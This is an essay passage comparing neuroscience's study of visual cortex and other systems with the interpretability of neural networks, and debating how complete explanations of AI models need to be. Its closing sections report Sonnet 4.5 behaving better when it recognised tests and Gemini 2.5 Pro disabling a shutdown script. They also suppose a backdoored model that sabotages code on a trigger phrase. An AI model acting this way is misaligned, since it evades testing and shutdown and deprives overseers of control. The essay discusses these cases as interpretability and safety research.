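Since about 2019, researchers have partly avoided the circular problem by having a computer search for a neuron's preferred image. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, used a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. They showed a monkey a set of these pictures, recorded how strongly a neuron fired at each, and combined the lists behind the most effective ones to make the next set. After many rounds, the evolved pictures activated neurons more strongly than large numbers of natural images did. Neurons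 also tended to respond more strongly to new images that looked more like their evolved pictures.

*Neural population control via deep image synthesis* (Bashivan, 2019) used a different approach in V4. The researchers fitted an artificial network to the responses of V4 recording sites, used it to design images that should produce a chosen pattern of activity, and showed the images to monkeys. They could control neighbouring sites with overlapping receptive fields partly independently of one another. The method is much like the feature visualisation that the Circuits researchers used on curve detectors, except that here the network is a model of the brain.

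These methods find images that a neuron responds to strongly, without assuming that it prefers curves or faces. A researcher still has to work out which properties of the images cause the response.

A neuron's preferred image may also be only half of its description. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports recordings from 453 V1 and 394 V4 neurons in macaques. Some neurons were silent for most images, while others fired at a range of rates. For the second type, the researchers examined the images that activated each neuron most and least. The least activating images also resembled one another, so a low firing rate seemed to indicate that a particular set of features was present. Describing such a neuron only by what excites it would miss this, as would examining only one end of a language model neuron's activation range.

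### Face patches and the axis code

The best-known success beyond V1 is the study of face patches, small regions of IT where many neurons respond more to faces than to other objects. Researchers find these patches with functional MRI, a brain scan that tracks changes in blood oxygen, and can then place electrodes in them.

Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, proposed a very simple rule for how these neurons represent different faces. They described each face by 50 numbers. Half were for shape, such as the positions of the eyes and mouth, and half were for appearance, meaning the pattern of light and dark that remains after the shape has been standardised. A face cell's firing rate was then a weighted sum of these numbers:

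response = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + c₅₀f₅₀ + c₀

Here f₁ to f₅₀ describe the face, and the weights c₁ to c₅₀ define a direction in the 50-dimensional space of faces, which the researchers call the cell's preferred axis. The cell's response depends on a face's position along that axis and does not change when the face varies in the 49 directions at right angles to it.

Very different faces can therefore produce the same response in one cell. Suppose a cell responds to only two features and fires at 10 + 2f₁ + f₂ spikes per second. Faces with the values (2, 1) and (0, 5) both produce 15 spikes per second. Chang and Tsao confirmed this prediction by constructing faces that looked drastically different but produced identical responses in individual cells. This is strong evidence against the idea that each cell stands for a particular person.

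With enough cells, researchers can also run the calculation backwards, from the responses to the face. If a second cell fires at 10 + f₁ − f₂, and the two cells fire at 15 and 11, the only face that fits is (2, 1). Real responses are noisy, so it helps to have many more cells than features. Chang and Tsao used the responses of 205 cells in two face patches to estimate the 50 numbers for a face, then turned those numbers back into a picture, which closely resembled the face the monkey had seen. Because the method can only produce faces, the evidence that it worked is the picture's resemblance to that particular face, not its realism.

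Rossion and Taubert (2017), in a commentary also called *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, objected to press reports that the study had cracked the code for recognising faces. Researchers had known for decades that face cells respond differently to different individuals, and had already proposed that populations of cells represent identity. Rossion and Taubert considered the rival theory of one cell per person a straw man. Their criticism of the idea's novelty is fair, but the earlier proposals did not give a formula that could predict responses to new faces and reconstruct the faces from neural activity.

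Later evidence suggests that the code is even simpler in one respect. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* swapped the eyes, mouths, heads and bodies of different macaques in realistic images. The neurons responded mostly to individual features and hardly at all to particular combinations. A weighted sum would behave this way, because changing the eyes would have the same effect whichever mouth the face had.

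### A map of objects

Researchers next looked for similar axes for objects in general. Faces all have the same layout, so researchers could measure the position of each part, but no such scheme covers both a teapot and a horse. In *A map of object space in primate inferotemporal cortex*, Bao, She and colleagues (2020) instead took their features from AlexNet, an artificial network that processes images. They ran pictures of 51 objects, each from 24 angles, through AlexNet and found the dimensions along which activity in one of its late layers varied most.

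The two main dimensions roughly separate spiky objects from stubby ones and animate objects from inanimate ones. Together they divide objects into four groups, and the researchers found a network of neurons in IT for each group. Face patches form the network for stubby animate objects, and body patches form the one for spiky animate objects. The researchers had evidence of a third network, for spiky inanimate objects, and the map led them to look for and find a fourth, for stubby inanimate objects. They could reconstruct objects reasonably well from the pooled responses of all four networks.

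Pinglei Bao told Caltech Magazine, in *Object Lesson*, that to his knowledge this was the first time a deep network had correctly predicted an unknown feature of the brain. He also thought researchers were very close to working out how the primate brain recognises objects. The prediction is impressive because the fourth network might not have existed. But the map describes how neurons are arranged and what they broadly prefer, not how the brain computes those preferences. As of 2023, the regions with known specialisations covered only about half of monkey IT.

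### A code that changes in 20 milliseconds

The axis code assumes that each cell has one axis. In March 2026, Shi, Bi, Doris Tsao and colleagues reported in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* that this is wrong for face cells. Tsao had helped to develop the axis code.

The team showed macaques 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects for 150 milliseconds each. For every cell, they fitted one axis to its responses to faces and another to its responses to objects, using the same AlexNet features for both. The two axes should have matched if the cell had a single fixed axis, but they were almost unrelated. Nearly all the object axes pointed towards the part of the feature space where faces lie, while the face axes pointed in many directions.

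The researchers found the reason by analysing the responses in 20-millisecond steps. Between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, the cells' face axes agreed with their object axes, so the cells fired more for pictures that were more like faces. At around 100 milliseconds, the face axes changed across the whole population in less than 20 milliseconds. In one of the patches, the axes of 62% of cells clearly reversed direction along the two main dimensions. The cells also became sensitive to finer details, such as the distance between the eyes or the shape of the chin. Nothing similar happened when the monkeys saw other objects.

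Because of the switch, a decoder trained on the late responses reconstructed faces reasonably well from those responses but failed completely on the early ones. A decoder trained on the early responses also failed on the late ones. When the researchers used many cells, the late responses were better for telling individual faces apart. They concluded that the early phase detects a face and the later phase identifies it.

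A weighted sum still describes the cells well within each phase, so this result doesn't overturn the whole axis code. But a cell's axis changes between phases, and an axis fitted to the entire response mixes two different codes. Researchers had missed this in one of the most closely studied parts of the visual system beyond V1 because they described neurons in the standard way, by a fixed relation between stimulus and firing rate.

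### Were face cells an unusually easy case?

Face cells were easier to study than other IT neurons for several reasons, some of which Chang and Tsao mention. The cells are concentrated in patches that a scan can locate, so researchers who place an electrode there are likely to find many of them. Faces also have such similar layouts that relatively few numbers can describe their differences. And researchers already knew which category of images to use, which removed much of the circular problem.

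These cells were therefore like the promising components in the earlier example about selection, and success with them is weak evidence of how well the same methods will work on an arbitrary IT neuron. Even within the patches, only a little over half of the visually responsive cells in the 2026 study met the researchers' threshold for face selectivity.

The object map is the best evidence that face cells are not a special case, since the same kind of formula describes cells in other parts of IT. The idea may extend to other species. *A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew* applied the same object space to tree shrews and found cells with different preferred axes, including face-selective cells, across their visual areas. Shi and colleagues also found that many neurons outside the face patches change their axes for their preferred stimuli, though usually less strongly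 and less consistently than inside them. Face cells may therefore follow the same general principles as their neighbours but be much easier to describe.

### Predicting neurons with object-recognition networks

While some researchers looked for properties they could name, others began to measure only how well a model could predict a neuron's responses. *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and Cadieu, 2014) compared many networks with a layered structure loosely based on the visual system. Networks that were better at sorting objects into categories also tended to be better at predicting the responses of IT neurons. Researchers could therefore improve their models of IT by training networks on object recognition, without recordings from the brain.

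Researchers usually model these neurons the way they modeled V1 with VGG-19. They fit a weighted sum of one layer's activations to the neurons' responses, then test it on pictures they had left out. The equation has the same form as the axis code, but Chang and Tsao chose features with a known meaning, while these features are whatever the network has learned, possibly thousands of them.

*Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved with a stimulus-computable model of the ventral visual stream* predicted responses in V4 and IT well by fitting each layer of a trained network to electrode recordings. Earlier layers predicted V4 better, and later layers predicted IT better, so the order of the layers roughly matched the order of the areas. After a correction for random variation in the responses, the best layers had median correlations of 0.95 for V4 and 0.88 for IT,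 which means they explained about 90% and 77% of the explainable variance.

That is much higher than the 51.6% that Cadena and colleagues reached in V1, but the figures come from different pictures and recordings. An electrode can also pick up several neurons at once, which averages out some of the differences between them. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* tested both areas with the same family of networks and found V1 easier to predict than V4. So high scores in V4 and IT do not show that researchers understand these areas better than V1.

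### One opaque system for another

The objection to explaining V1 with VGG-19 applies here too, because such a model replaces one system nobody understands with another. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *AI, monkey brains, and the virtue of small thinking* makes this point about the large networks neuroscientists use. Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist there, told The Public's Radio in *Scientists make a pocket sized AI brain with help from monkey neurons* that AI systems are as poorly understood as the brain.

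A network can also predict a neuron's responses for the wrong reason. Suppose a neuron responds to round shapes, a network unit responds to the texture of fruit, and most round things in the test pictures are fruit. The unit will predict the neuron well. Researchers would have to show a plain ball and a flat sheet of orange peel to find the mistake, but tests on large collections of photographs seldom separate properties this way.

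In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well, After Training and Fitting*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues tested nine network designs against brain scans of people looking at 62 pictures of objects. They measured whether pictures that produced similar activity in human IT also did so in the networks. After training and fitting, all nine designs predicted IT activity well, so a good score on its own can't show which of them, if any, works like the brain.

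The researchers who used a network to control V4 replied that the models were already useful whether or not anyone understood how they worked, as Neuroscience News reported in *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity*. Controlling V4 is also a harder test than predicting responses to ordinary photographs, because the images are new and the network has to predict their effects correctly. This answers the charge that the models merely fit data, but not the complaint about understanding, since a person can use a model to control neurons without being able to say what the neurons compute.

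A better reply is that a network is much easier to study than a brain. Researchers can record every unit, remove any connection and repeat an experiment as often as they like. A network's failures can also be informative, as the model of Shi and colleagues illustrates. AlexNet's units have fixed axes, so they cannot reproduce the switch in face cells. This suggested that the brain needs something AlexNet lacks, probably connections between neurons within the same area. When the researchers built a small network in which neurons inhibited one another, its axes reversed.

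### Compact models of V4

Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2020) noted that models of V4 neurons relied on hundreds of filters, which made it hard to describe any one neuron briefly. In *Interpretable modeling of neurons in cortical area V4 via compressed convolutional neural networks*, they used compression to reduce the number of filters.

Cowley and colleagues took this further in a study published in *Nature* in February 2026. According to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, they showed macaques carefully chosen natural images and trained large models that predicted the responses of V4 neurons more than 30% better than competing models. They then compressed the large model to about a thousandth of its size, small enough to attach to an email.

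The compact models were simple enough for the researchers to follow their steps. All of them began by breaking an image into similar basic features, such as edges and colours, but each combined these features differently, which gave each model neuron its own preference. One group of V4 neurons responded to dots. Cowley suggests that this could help with finding eyes, though detecting dots would be useful for many other things.

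This is the most direct answer so far to the complaint about opacity, because it starts with accurate prediction and ends with a mechanism people can understand. It also suggests that much of a large model's size is unnecessary for describing a single neuron. But this is the model's mechanism, and a V4 neuron might produce the same responses in a different way, just as a transcoder can compute the right output differently from the MLP layer it replaces. Researchers could test this by checking whether the V1 and V2 neurons that connect to a dot detector supply the features the compact model uses.

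### What carried over from V1

The basic architecture of the V1 models also worked well for later areas. *Neural Tuning Size in a Model of Primate Visual Processing* uses a model called HMAX, which repeats V1's two steps up to IT. Its first layer detects edges at a particular place, like simple cells, and its second still detects them if they shift slightly, like complex cells. The next layer detects larger patterns, such as part of a face, at a rough location, and the last detects them anywhere. The convolutional networks that predict responses in V4 and IT also stack many layers of filters and simple nonlinearities.

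Normalisation also helped to model later visual areas. In *A Two-Stage Cascade Model of BOLD Responses in Human Visual Cortex*, Kay, Winawer and colleagues (2013) modelled human brain scans with oriented filters and normalisation, followed by a second stage that included another form of normalisation. The same model fitted both V1 and later areas, with different settings. Later areas had larger receptive fields, stronger normalisation and more sensitivity to changes in contrast across an image, such as bold stripes beside faint ones. Normalisation, first described in V1, therefore seems to be a general part of visual processing.

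Researchers also kept the experimental method of showing controlled images, fitting a formula and testing it on new images. This method worked best when they changed the images to suit each visual area. Gratings had revealed little about V2, but textures built from V1's filters revealed more.

Researchers did not find a short list of properties that described most neurons in a later area, as orientation had seemed to in V1. Texture statistics distinguish V2 from V1 but do not specify what each V2 neuron does. Curvature describes a selected group of V4 neurons moderately well. In IT, the most successful descriptions rely on features taken from artificial networks, and face cells change what they encode partway through a response. Each area required a new idea about which stimuli to use, and only V2's came from success in the previous area.

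## How far does the comparison with neuroscience hold?

Neuroscientists studying V1 had to work with noisy recordings from a small, unrepresentative sample of neurons. Interpretability researchers have far better access to the systems they study. If poor access was what held neuroscience back, early successes in interpretability might be a better guide to the rest of a network than the early successes in V1 were to the rest of the visual system.

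### What researchers can do with a network

Chris Olah listed the advantages of studying artificial neural networks rather than brains in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Researchers can record how every neuron responds to millions of inputs, without noise. They can return to the same neurons later, whereas a neuroscientist soon loses access to a recorded neuron permanently. They can also read the strength and sign of every connection, set any neuron to any value, and edit single weights. Teams in different places can study the same network.

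Some networks also have far fewer neurons to explain than brains do. A convolutional network uses the same weights at every place in a picture, so most of its neurons are copies of one another. Olah put human V1 at about 150 million neurons and the early layers of InceptionV1 at about 1,000 distinct ones. This advantage is smaller in current language models, since the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million MLP neurons. But AI agents can now do much of the work of explaining neurons, as they did for Goodfire.

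Better access helps with some of Olshausen and Field's five problems more than others:

| Problem in V1 | What access to a network solves | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Biased sampling | Researchers can record every neuron, including quiet ones | They still choose which ones to explain and publish |
| Biased stimuli | They can test millions of ordinary inputs | They cannot test all inputs, and may omit unusual ones that matter |
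| Biased theories | Anyone can check a claim on the same model | Researchers may still prefer tidy stories and leave out failures |
| Interdependence and context | They know every connection and can alter any group of parts | There are too many groups to test |
| Ecological deviance | They can test explanations on the text a model handles in use | The explanations may fail on that text |

No amount of automation could test every input to a model like GPT-2 or every combination of its parts. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token texts, and the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form more than 10⁴³ groups that a researcher could ablate. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on what neuroscience and machine learning have borrowed from each other, cites proofs that the number of interventions needed to fully understand a circuit can grow exponentially with the number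 of neurons. These proofs concern the worst case, and trained networks may be easier to understand, but researchers can't assume so.

### A microprocessor as a test case

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience methods to a system that engineers already understood. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, with slight changes, in the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed the connections among its 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours, and counted a spike each time a transistor switched on.

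| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | The chip has one physical type, used in different circuits |
| Disabling transistors one at a time | Some that only one game needed | No transistor specialises in a game |
| Measuring responses to screen brightness | A few with strong preferences | The five examples shown do not directly control brightness |
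| Correlating transistors | Weak links between pairs but strong coordination overall, as in brains | The interactions are very simple |
| Averaging activity by region | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Predicting one region's activity from another's | Some real influences between regions | It also missed real influences and found false ones |
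| Reducing all activity to six patterns | Patterns that matched the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | The signals are real but explain little of the processing |

For the second test, Jonas and Kording forced each transistor to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Damaging any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and damaging any one of another 1,560 stopped every game. Damaging any one of a further 186 stopped only one game, so a researcher who didn't know how the chip worked might have called some of them "*Donkey Kong* transistors".

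Transistors carry out small steps, such as part of adding two binary digits, that any program can use. If *Donkey Kong* were the only one of the three games to need a particular step before its first frame, the transistors for that step would look specific to it, although a fourth game might need them too. The lesions correctly showed which transistors each game needed, but the chip doesn't divide its work by game. Ablations of attention heads can mislead in the same way. A head needed to choose between two names may have a more general job, such as copying a selected item, as the overlap with the coloured-objects task suggested.

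Jonas and Kording thought that lesions would be more informative if researchers could make the chip repeat a single operation, and that they could have searched for an adder if they had known about adders in advance. Interpretability researchers often have both advantages. They tested induction heads on repeated random tokens, and they recognised the method for modular addition because they knew the trigonometry. Both advantages are harder to get when nobody knows which operations a model performs.

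The chip is an imperfect stand-in for a neural network. According to the blog post *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, chip designers developed hardware and software largely separately, and engineers working on transistors hardly thought about the logic of video games. Studying a transistor therefore reveals unusually little about what a program does. In a neural network, training adjusts all the weights to improve the final output, so a single neuron may be more closely related to something a person can name, such as Colorado. However, Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* suggests that researchers might succeed with a chip by describing it one module at a time, whereas nobody knows what the brain's modules are. There is also no agreed list of a language model's modules.

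The study also didn't test every method interpretability researchers use. Jonas and Kording grouped transistors by their connections, but didn't try to work upwards from transistors to logic gates and adders, which would be closer to reading algorithms from a network's weights. Their results are strong evidence that complete recordings are not enough to understand a system, but weaker evidence that every method of analysing a fully accessible system would fail.

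### The roundworm's wiring

The hermaphrodite roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists can identify the same neurons in every individual. They published a map of the connections in 1986, but it was incomplete. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) notes that earlier attempts to fill a major gap assumed, without justification, that a few reconstructed neurons were representative of others.

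The wiring map of the worm *C. elegans* helped suggest what individual neurons might do, and damaging some single neurons markedly changes the worm's behaviour. But more than 30 years after the map was published, *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans* (2019) reported that the wiring could not be used to predict how the nervous system as a whole produces behaviour.

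This was partly because the map showed which neurons connect, but not reliably whether a connection excites or inhibits its target, or how strongly. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023) measured how neurons responded when others were activated one at a time. The responses differed from predictions based on anatomy, partly because neurons also release signalling molecules that reach cells they are not wired to. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) likewise found that a simulation based on the wiring sorted neurons into different groups from those in the measured signals.

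Researchers have since made progress by combining the wiring with measurements. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) models a small set of neurons involved in forward and backward movement, and compares the model's responses with those in the atlas. But The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) still treats "cracking the worm" as a goal, and proposes mapping the worm's molecules as well as its wiring and activity.

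The worm's map lacks information that a neural network's weights contain, so the worm is less of a reason to doubt interpretability than it may seem. ARC's 432-parameter model is a more relevant case, because researchers can see everything in it and still have not fully explained it.

### Explanations of random networks

Easy access to a network's internals also makes it easy to find meaningless patterns. A dead salmon in a brain scanner seemed to respond to emotions because the analysis tested many points in its brain without correcting for the number of tests. If an AI agent tests 1,000 false hypotheses about a network at the 5% significance level, it will accept about 50 of them.

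Méloux and colleagues consider this the easy case, since standard corrections remove such errors. In harder cases the pattern is real, but the network did not learn it. The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using the activations of Google's 2018 language model BERT. The classifiers beat random guessing at every layer. They then repeated the test on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The classifiers did not do significantly better with the trained model than with the random copies at any layer, although the later layers showed an upward trend.

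The likely reason is that random layers still pass on information about the words in a text, which would also explain the readable features that sparse autoencoders find in random networks. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, but the result shows that beating random guesses is poor evidence that it did.

The proposed test compares the score from the trained network with scores from the random ones:

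p = (1 + number of random networks scoring at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none matches, 20 random networks are enough to bring p below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Some findings hold up when trained networks are compared with random ones. The middle layers of the trained BERT were significantly better than random layers for identifying parts of speech. In Pythia-160M, a classifier using only the token embeddings explained about 45% of the variance in where places are on a map. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and by the final layers the trained model was significantly better than the random ones.

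Another problem is that several explanations can fit the same network equally well. Méloux and colleagues give the example of a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either part is 1. Either part alone is enough to give the right answer, so a circuit containing A, B or both is perfectly faithful. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A and B.

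An intervention can settle the question. If researchers force A to 0 when the input is 1, the real network still outputs 1 because of B, but the circuit with only A would output 0. The same test on B rules out the circuit with only B. Access to the network solves the problem here, but in a large model with many backup routes, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish between the explanations.

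The paper therefore recommends that researchers specify which inputs and interventions an explanation should cover, report its error and uncertainty, and list every explanation that fits if they cannot single one out. It also recommends comparing results with suitable controls, such as networks with some layers randomised, shuffled labels or snapshots from early in training. Many of these controls require few resources. Exploratory work would be exempt.

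Neuroscientists have no equivalent of the main control because they cannot build a brain with normal anatomy and random connections. But passing this control shows only that training contributed to a result, not that the explanation is correct, and the paper calls it a low bar.

### What neuroscientists now mean by understanding

Some neuroscientists doubt that better tools will be enough. Bence Ölveczky, of Harvard University, began by studying how the retina processes motion and how zebra finches sing. In The Transmitter's *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (2026), Ölveczky recalls that researchers could follow the signals from one group of neurons to the next and explain a complex computation as a series of simple steps. These successes encouraged Ölveczky to study the cortex, where many complex behaviours have proved hard to explain this way. The essay proposes new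 approaches and perhaps a new concept of "understanding", in which researchers accept the complexity of a distributed system instead of trying to break it into parts.

The brain may also have more than one way to perform the same skill. In *Teacher and performer*, a Sainsbury Wellcome Centre interview about rats that learn a piano-like task, Ölveczky describes the motor cortex as a teacher and discusses how the brain switches between a solution in the cortex and one below it. If the cortex teaches a skill that another circuit later performs, removing the cortex before learning could have a very different effect from removing it afterward, and neither experiment alone would reveal its role.

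Neuroscientists have not settled on a replacement for mechanistic explanation. The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience* calls for a broader account of how brains generate behaviour over time. *Trading places* holds that prediction alone can't replace explanation. It links causal explanation to predictions that remain correct when researchers intervene on the system, but adds that researchers must measure and manipulate the parts to identify those predictions. The proposal for the worm is more traditional, since it aims to model the whole animal from its molecules and neurons.

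Better recordings have not resolved this disagreement. Ba (2025) writes in *Mechanistic Interpretability* that neuroscientists became much better at recording brain activity over the past decade but still lack a mechanistic theory linking computation to intelligent behaviour. Such a theory may have become harder to find as researchers moved away from tightly controlled experiments.

### Networks can be retrained and redesigned

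The best reason to reject the analogy is that people make neural networks. Researchers know the training rule, the data and the architecture, and can save snapshots during training to see how a mechanism forms. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) includes the training process among the things researchers can study. Neuroscientists have no comparable record of how the primary visual cortex evolved, and they can't rerun that evolution with one condition changed.

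Researchers can also build a different network if one is too hard to interpret, whereas neuroscientists cannot redesign an animal's visual cortex to make it easier to explain. Cammarata reported that changes to InceptionV1's architecture made its last layer interpretable, and OpenAI trained language models with few connections. Future networks may therefore be easier to explain than today's, provided that developers are willing to accept any loss of capability.

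However, small networks trained on the same addition task learned different algorithms, so knowing the training rule is not enough to know what it produces. Redesigning networks also does not help with models already in use.

### Selection affects both fields

The best reason to take the analogy seriously is that researchers in any field who study what they can already explain will get a success rate that does not apply to the rest. This has little to do with how similar brains and networks are, though there is some evidence of similarity. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features* (2023) found signs of superposition in both image models and the visual cortex.

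Complete access to networks did not stop interpretability researchers from starting with parts that were easier to study, such as curve detectors and attention heads. Olah points out in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* that toy networks with few inputs are easy to understand fully because they don't have an enormous range of possible inputs. Success with them is therefore weak evidence about networks that do.

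Access does make the bias much easier to correct. The Allen Institute needed 243 mice to survey visual neurons, whereas an interpretability researcher can draw 100 random neurons from an open model with a line of code. Most of the work is in trying to explain those neurons and reporting the ones that remain unexplained.

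## Should researchers still aim to understand whole models?

Some leading researchers no longer think the field should aim to understand whole models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Other groups still think complete explanations are worth pursuing, but they disagree about what one should look like and whether people need to be able to read it.

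### The pragmatic programme

The Google DeepMind team gave several reasons for the change. Its own progress towards complete explanations had been disappointing, and so had other groups'. Sparse autoencoders still left large errors, and models often compensated for ablated parts. Models had started to work as agents that use tools over many steps, which existing methods handle badly. Newer models had also begun to show behaviours that safety researchers had previously only predicted and could now study directly.

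The team now starts from a goal that would make future AI safer, such as stopping models from behaving differently when someone tests them. It then chooses a proxy task, a measurable problem in a current model that should indicate progress towards that goal. Researchers try the simplest methods first, including ones that don't use the model's internals.

The Google DeepMind team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because it had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Anthropic's researchers derived a direction in activation space for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need to know how the model recognised tests. However, the direction might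 also have contained something related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it would have caused some of the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened but thinks it is important to check.

In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and, without analysing its internals, suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it clearly that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

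The team acknowledges that proxy tasks have an obvious weakness. A lie detector that responds only to phrases such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test but miss any lie the model planned more carefully. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that in practice researchers end up pursuing the score and neglecting understanding. The team responds that researchers should keep checking whether the task still tracks the goal, and replace it if it doesn't. That is sensible, but researchers have to notice when the task no longer tracks the goal, which is hardest for behaviours they have never seen.

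### The case for complete explanations

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares studying a model through its behaviour to fixing a program by printing a few values at a time. A debugger, which shows the program's whole state, can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that future AI will probably differ greatly from current models, and that a safety method is more likely to keep working if researchers know why it works.

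Gao thinks ambitious research has good measures of progress too. The strictest tests he can think of give every existing method a score of exactly zero, so researchers use weaker tests and gradually tighten them. His evidence of progress is OpenAI's work on models with few connections. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 attention heads of 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, while the new circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. But Gao acknowledges that randomly selected neurons in these models are not nearly as interpretable as the ones in the circuits, so the improvement, though real, is subject to the same selection problem as the early work.

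ARC wants to explain small models completely first, and argues that the field has put too little effort into this compared with partly explaining enormous ones. The Google DeepMind team wants stronger justification for studying toy models and GPT-2 small, because their quirks may not carry over to the most capable models. Results so far support both concerns. The circles found in the modular addition network also appeared in much larger models, but in a different form, and ARC still can't fully explain its 432-parameter model.

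ARC's plan depends on two assumptions, which its executive director, Paul Christiano, set out in *Returning to ARC*. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation. Christiano considers this very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always explained surprising results eventually. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour it explains. He gives this less than an even chance, but if it is true, an automatic search could find explanations much as training finds weights. ARC would use the explanations to predict when a model will start to behave differently, for example because it gives truthful answers only when it detects signs that it is in training.

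Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more optimistic about timing. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he predicted that within five to ten years researchers would have something like an MRI scan for AI, which could reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced models. Anthropic's own goal was to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei saw this as a race because he thought AI systems as capable as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million would be at most about 3% of the total.

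### The top-down criticism

In their AI Frontiers essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that mechanistic interpretability starts at the wrong level. Meteorologists do not predict the weather by tracing molecules, and psychologists do not explain a decision neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could reduce the behaviour of a large model, whose weights take up terabytes, to a paragraph. If that were possible, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model. Shortening an explanation also tends to remove rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

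Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record, calling the returns on a decade of work "roughly nonexistent". In one of their examples, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, but the pattern disappeared with a different dataset. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* disagrees, noting for instance that the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for state-space models, an alternative to transformers. This is a fair reply to the claim that nothing useful has come of the research, but better designs do not show that researchers can make models safer.

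Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons, such as one for honesty, and strengthens or weakens those patterns. Anthropic's intervention on Sonnet 4.5 was of this kind, and it is good evidence that top-down methods can be useful without explaining individual components.

The argument about length is weaker, because an explanation does not have to fit in a paragraph. Engineers look up the parts they need when they maintain programs too long for one person to remember. ARC does not even require its explanations to be human-readable. The argument about rare cases is stronger, but it also applies to top-down methods, since a single direction for honesty leaves out far more than a circuit does. Sonnet 4.5 also differs from the weather in that it behaved differently when it recognised a test, while the weather doesn't change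 when someone measures it.

### When a partial explanation is enough

How much of a model researchers need to explain depends on the claim they want to make. They can show that a model contains a harmful mechanism by finding just that mechanism, but to rule out harmful mechanisms, they have to account for everything in the model that could contain one.

Suppose a model has 10,000 components, and researchers have explained 9,500 of them. Ten of the components together make the model sabotage computer code whenever a certain phrase appears. If the 500 unexplained components were a random selection, the chance that they included all ten would be less than one in 10 trillion. The researchers would almost certainly have explained at least one of the ten and might have become suspicious.

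But the unexplained components are unlikely to be a random selection. Researchers usually explain a component by looking at text that activates it. They would have almost no such text for components that respond only to a very rare phrase, so all ten could easily be among the 500.

A high coverage score would not reveal the problem either. If the phrase appears in one text in a million, and an explanation that omits the mechanism raises the loss on that text from 2 to 10, the average loss rises by only 0.000008.

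The Google DeepMind team thinks networks have some clear structure that drives most behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and it is willing to ignore the tail or just limit its effects. The main risk is missing a mechanism hidden in the tail. Ignoring the tail is therefore fine for finding out why Gemini disabled a script, but not for showing that no other mechanism exists.

Finding an upper limit on the unexplained part's effects could be enough, however. Suppose the model sabotages code only if the score of a harmful output rises by at least 3. If each of the 500 unexplained components could raise it by at most 0.005, including any effects through later layers, together they could add no more than 2.5. Researchers could then show that these components alone couldn't cause sabotage, without explaining any of them. If the limit were 0.01 each, the total could reach 5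 and the argument would fail, even if the real effects mostly cancelled out. Researchers had the same difficulty in proofs about small transformers, with the weights they treated as noise. Developers could also delete the 500 components if they could accept losing any rare but useful abilities that depended on them.

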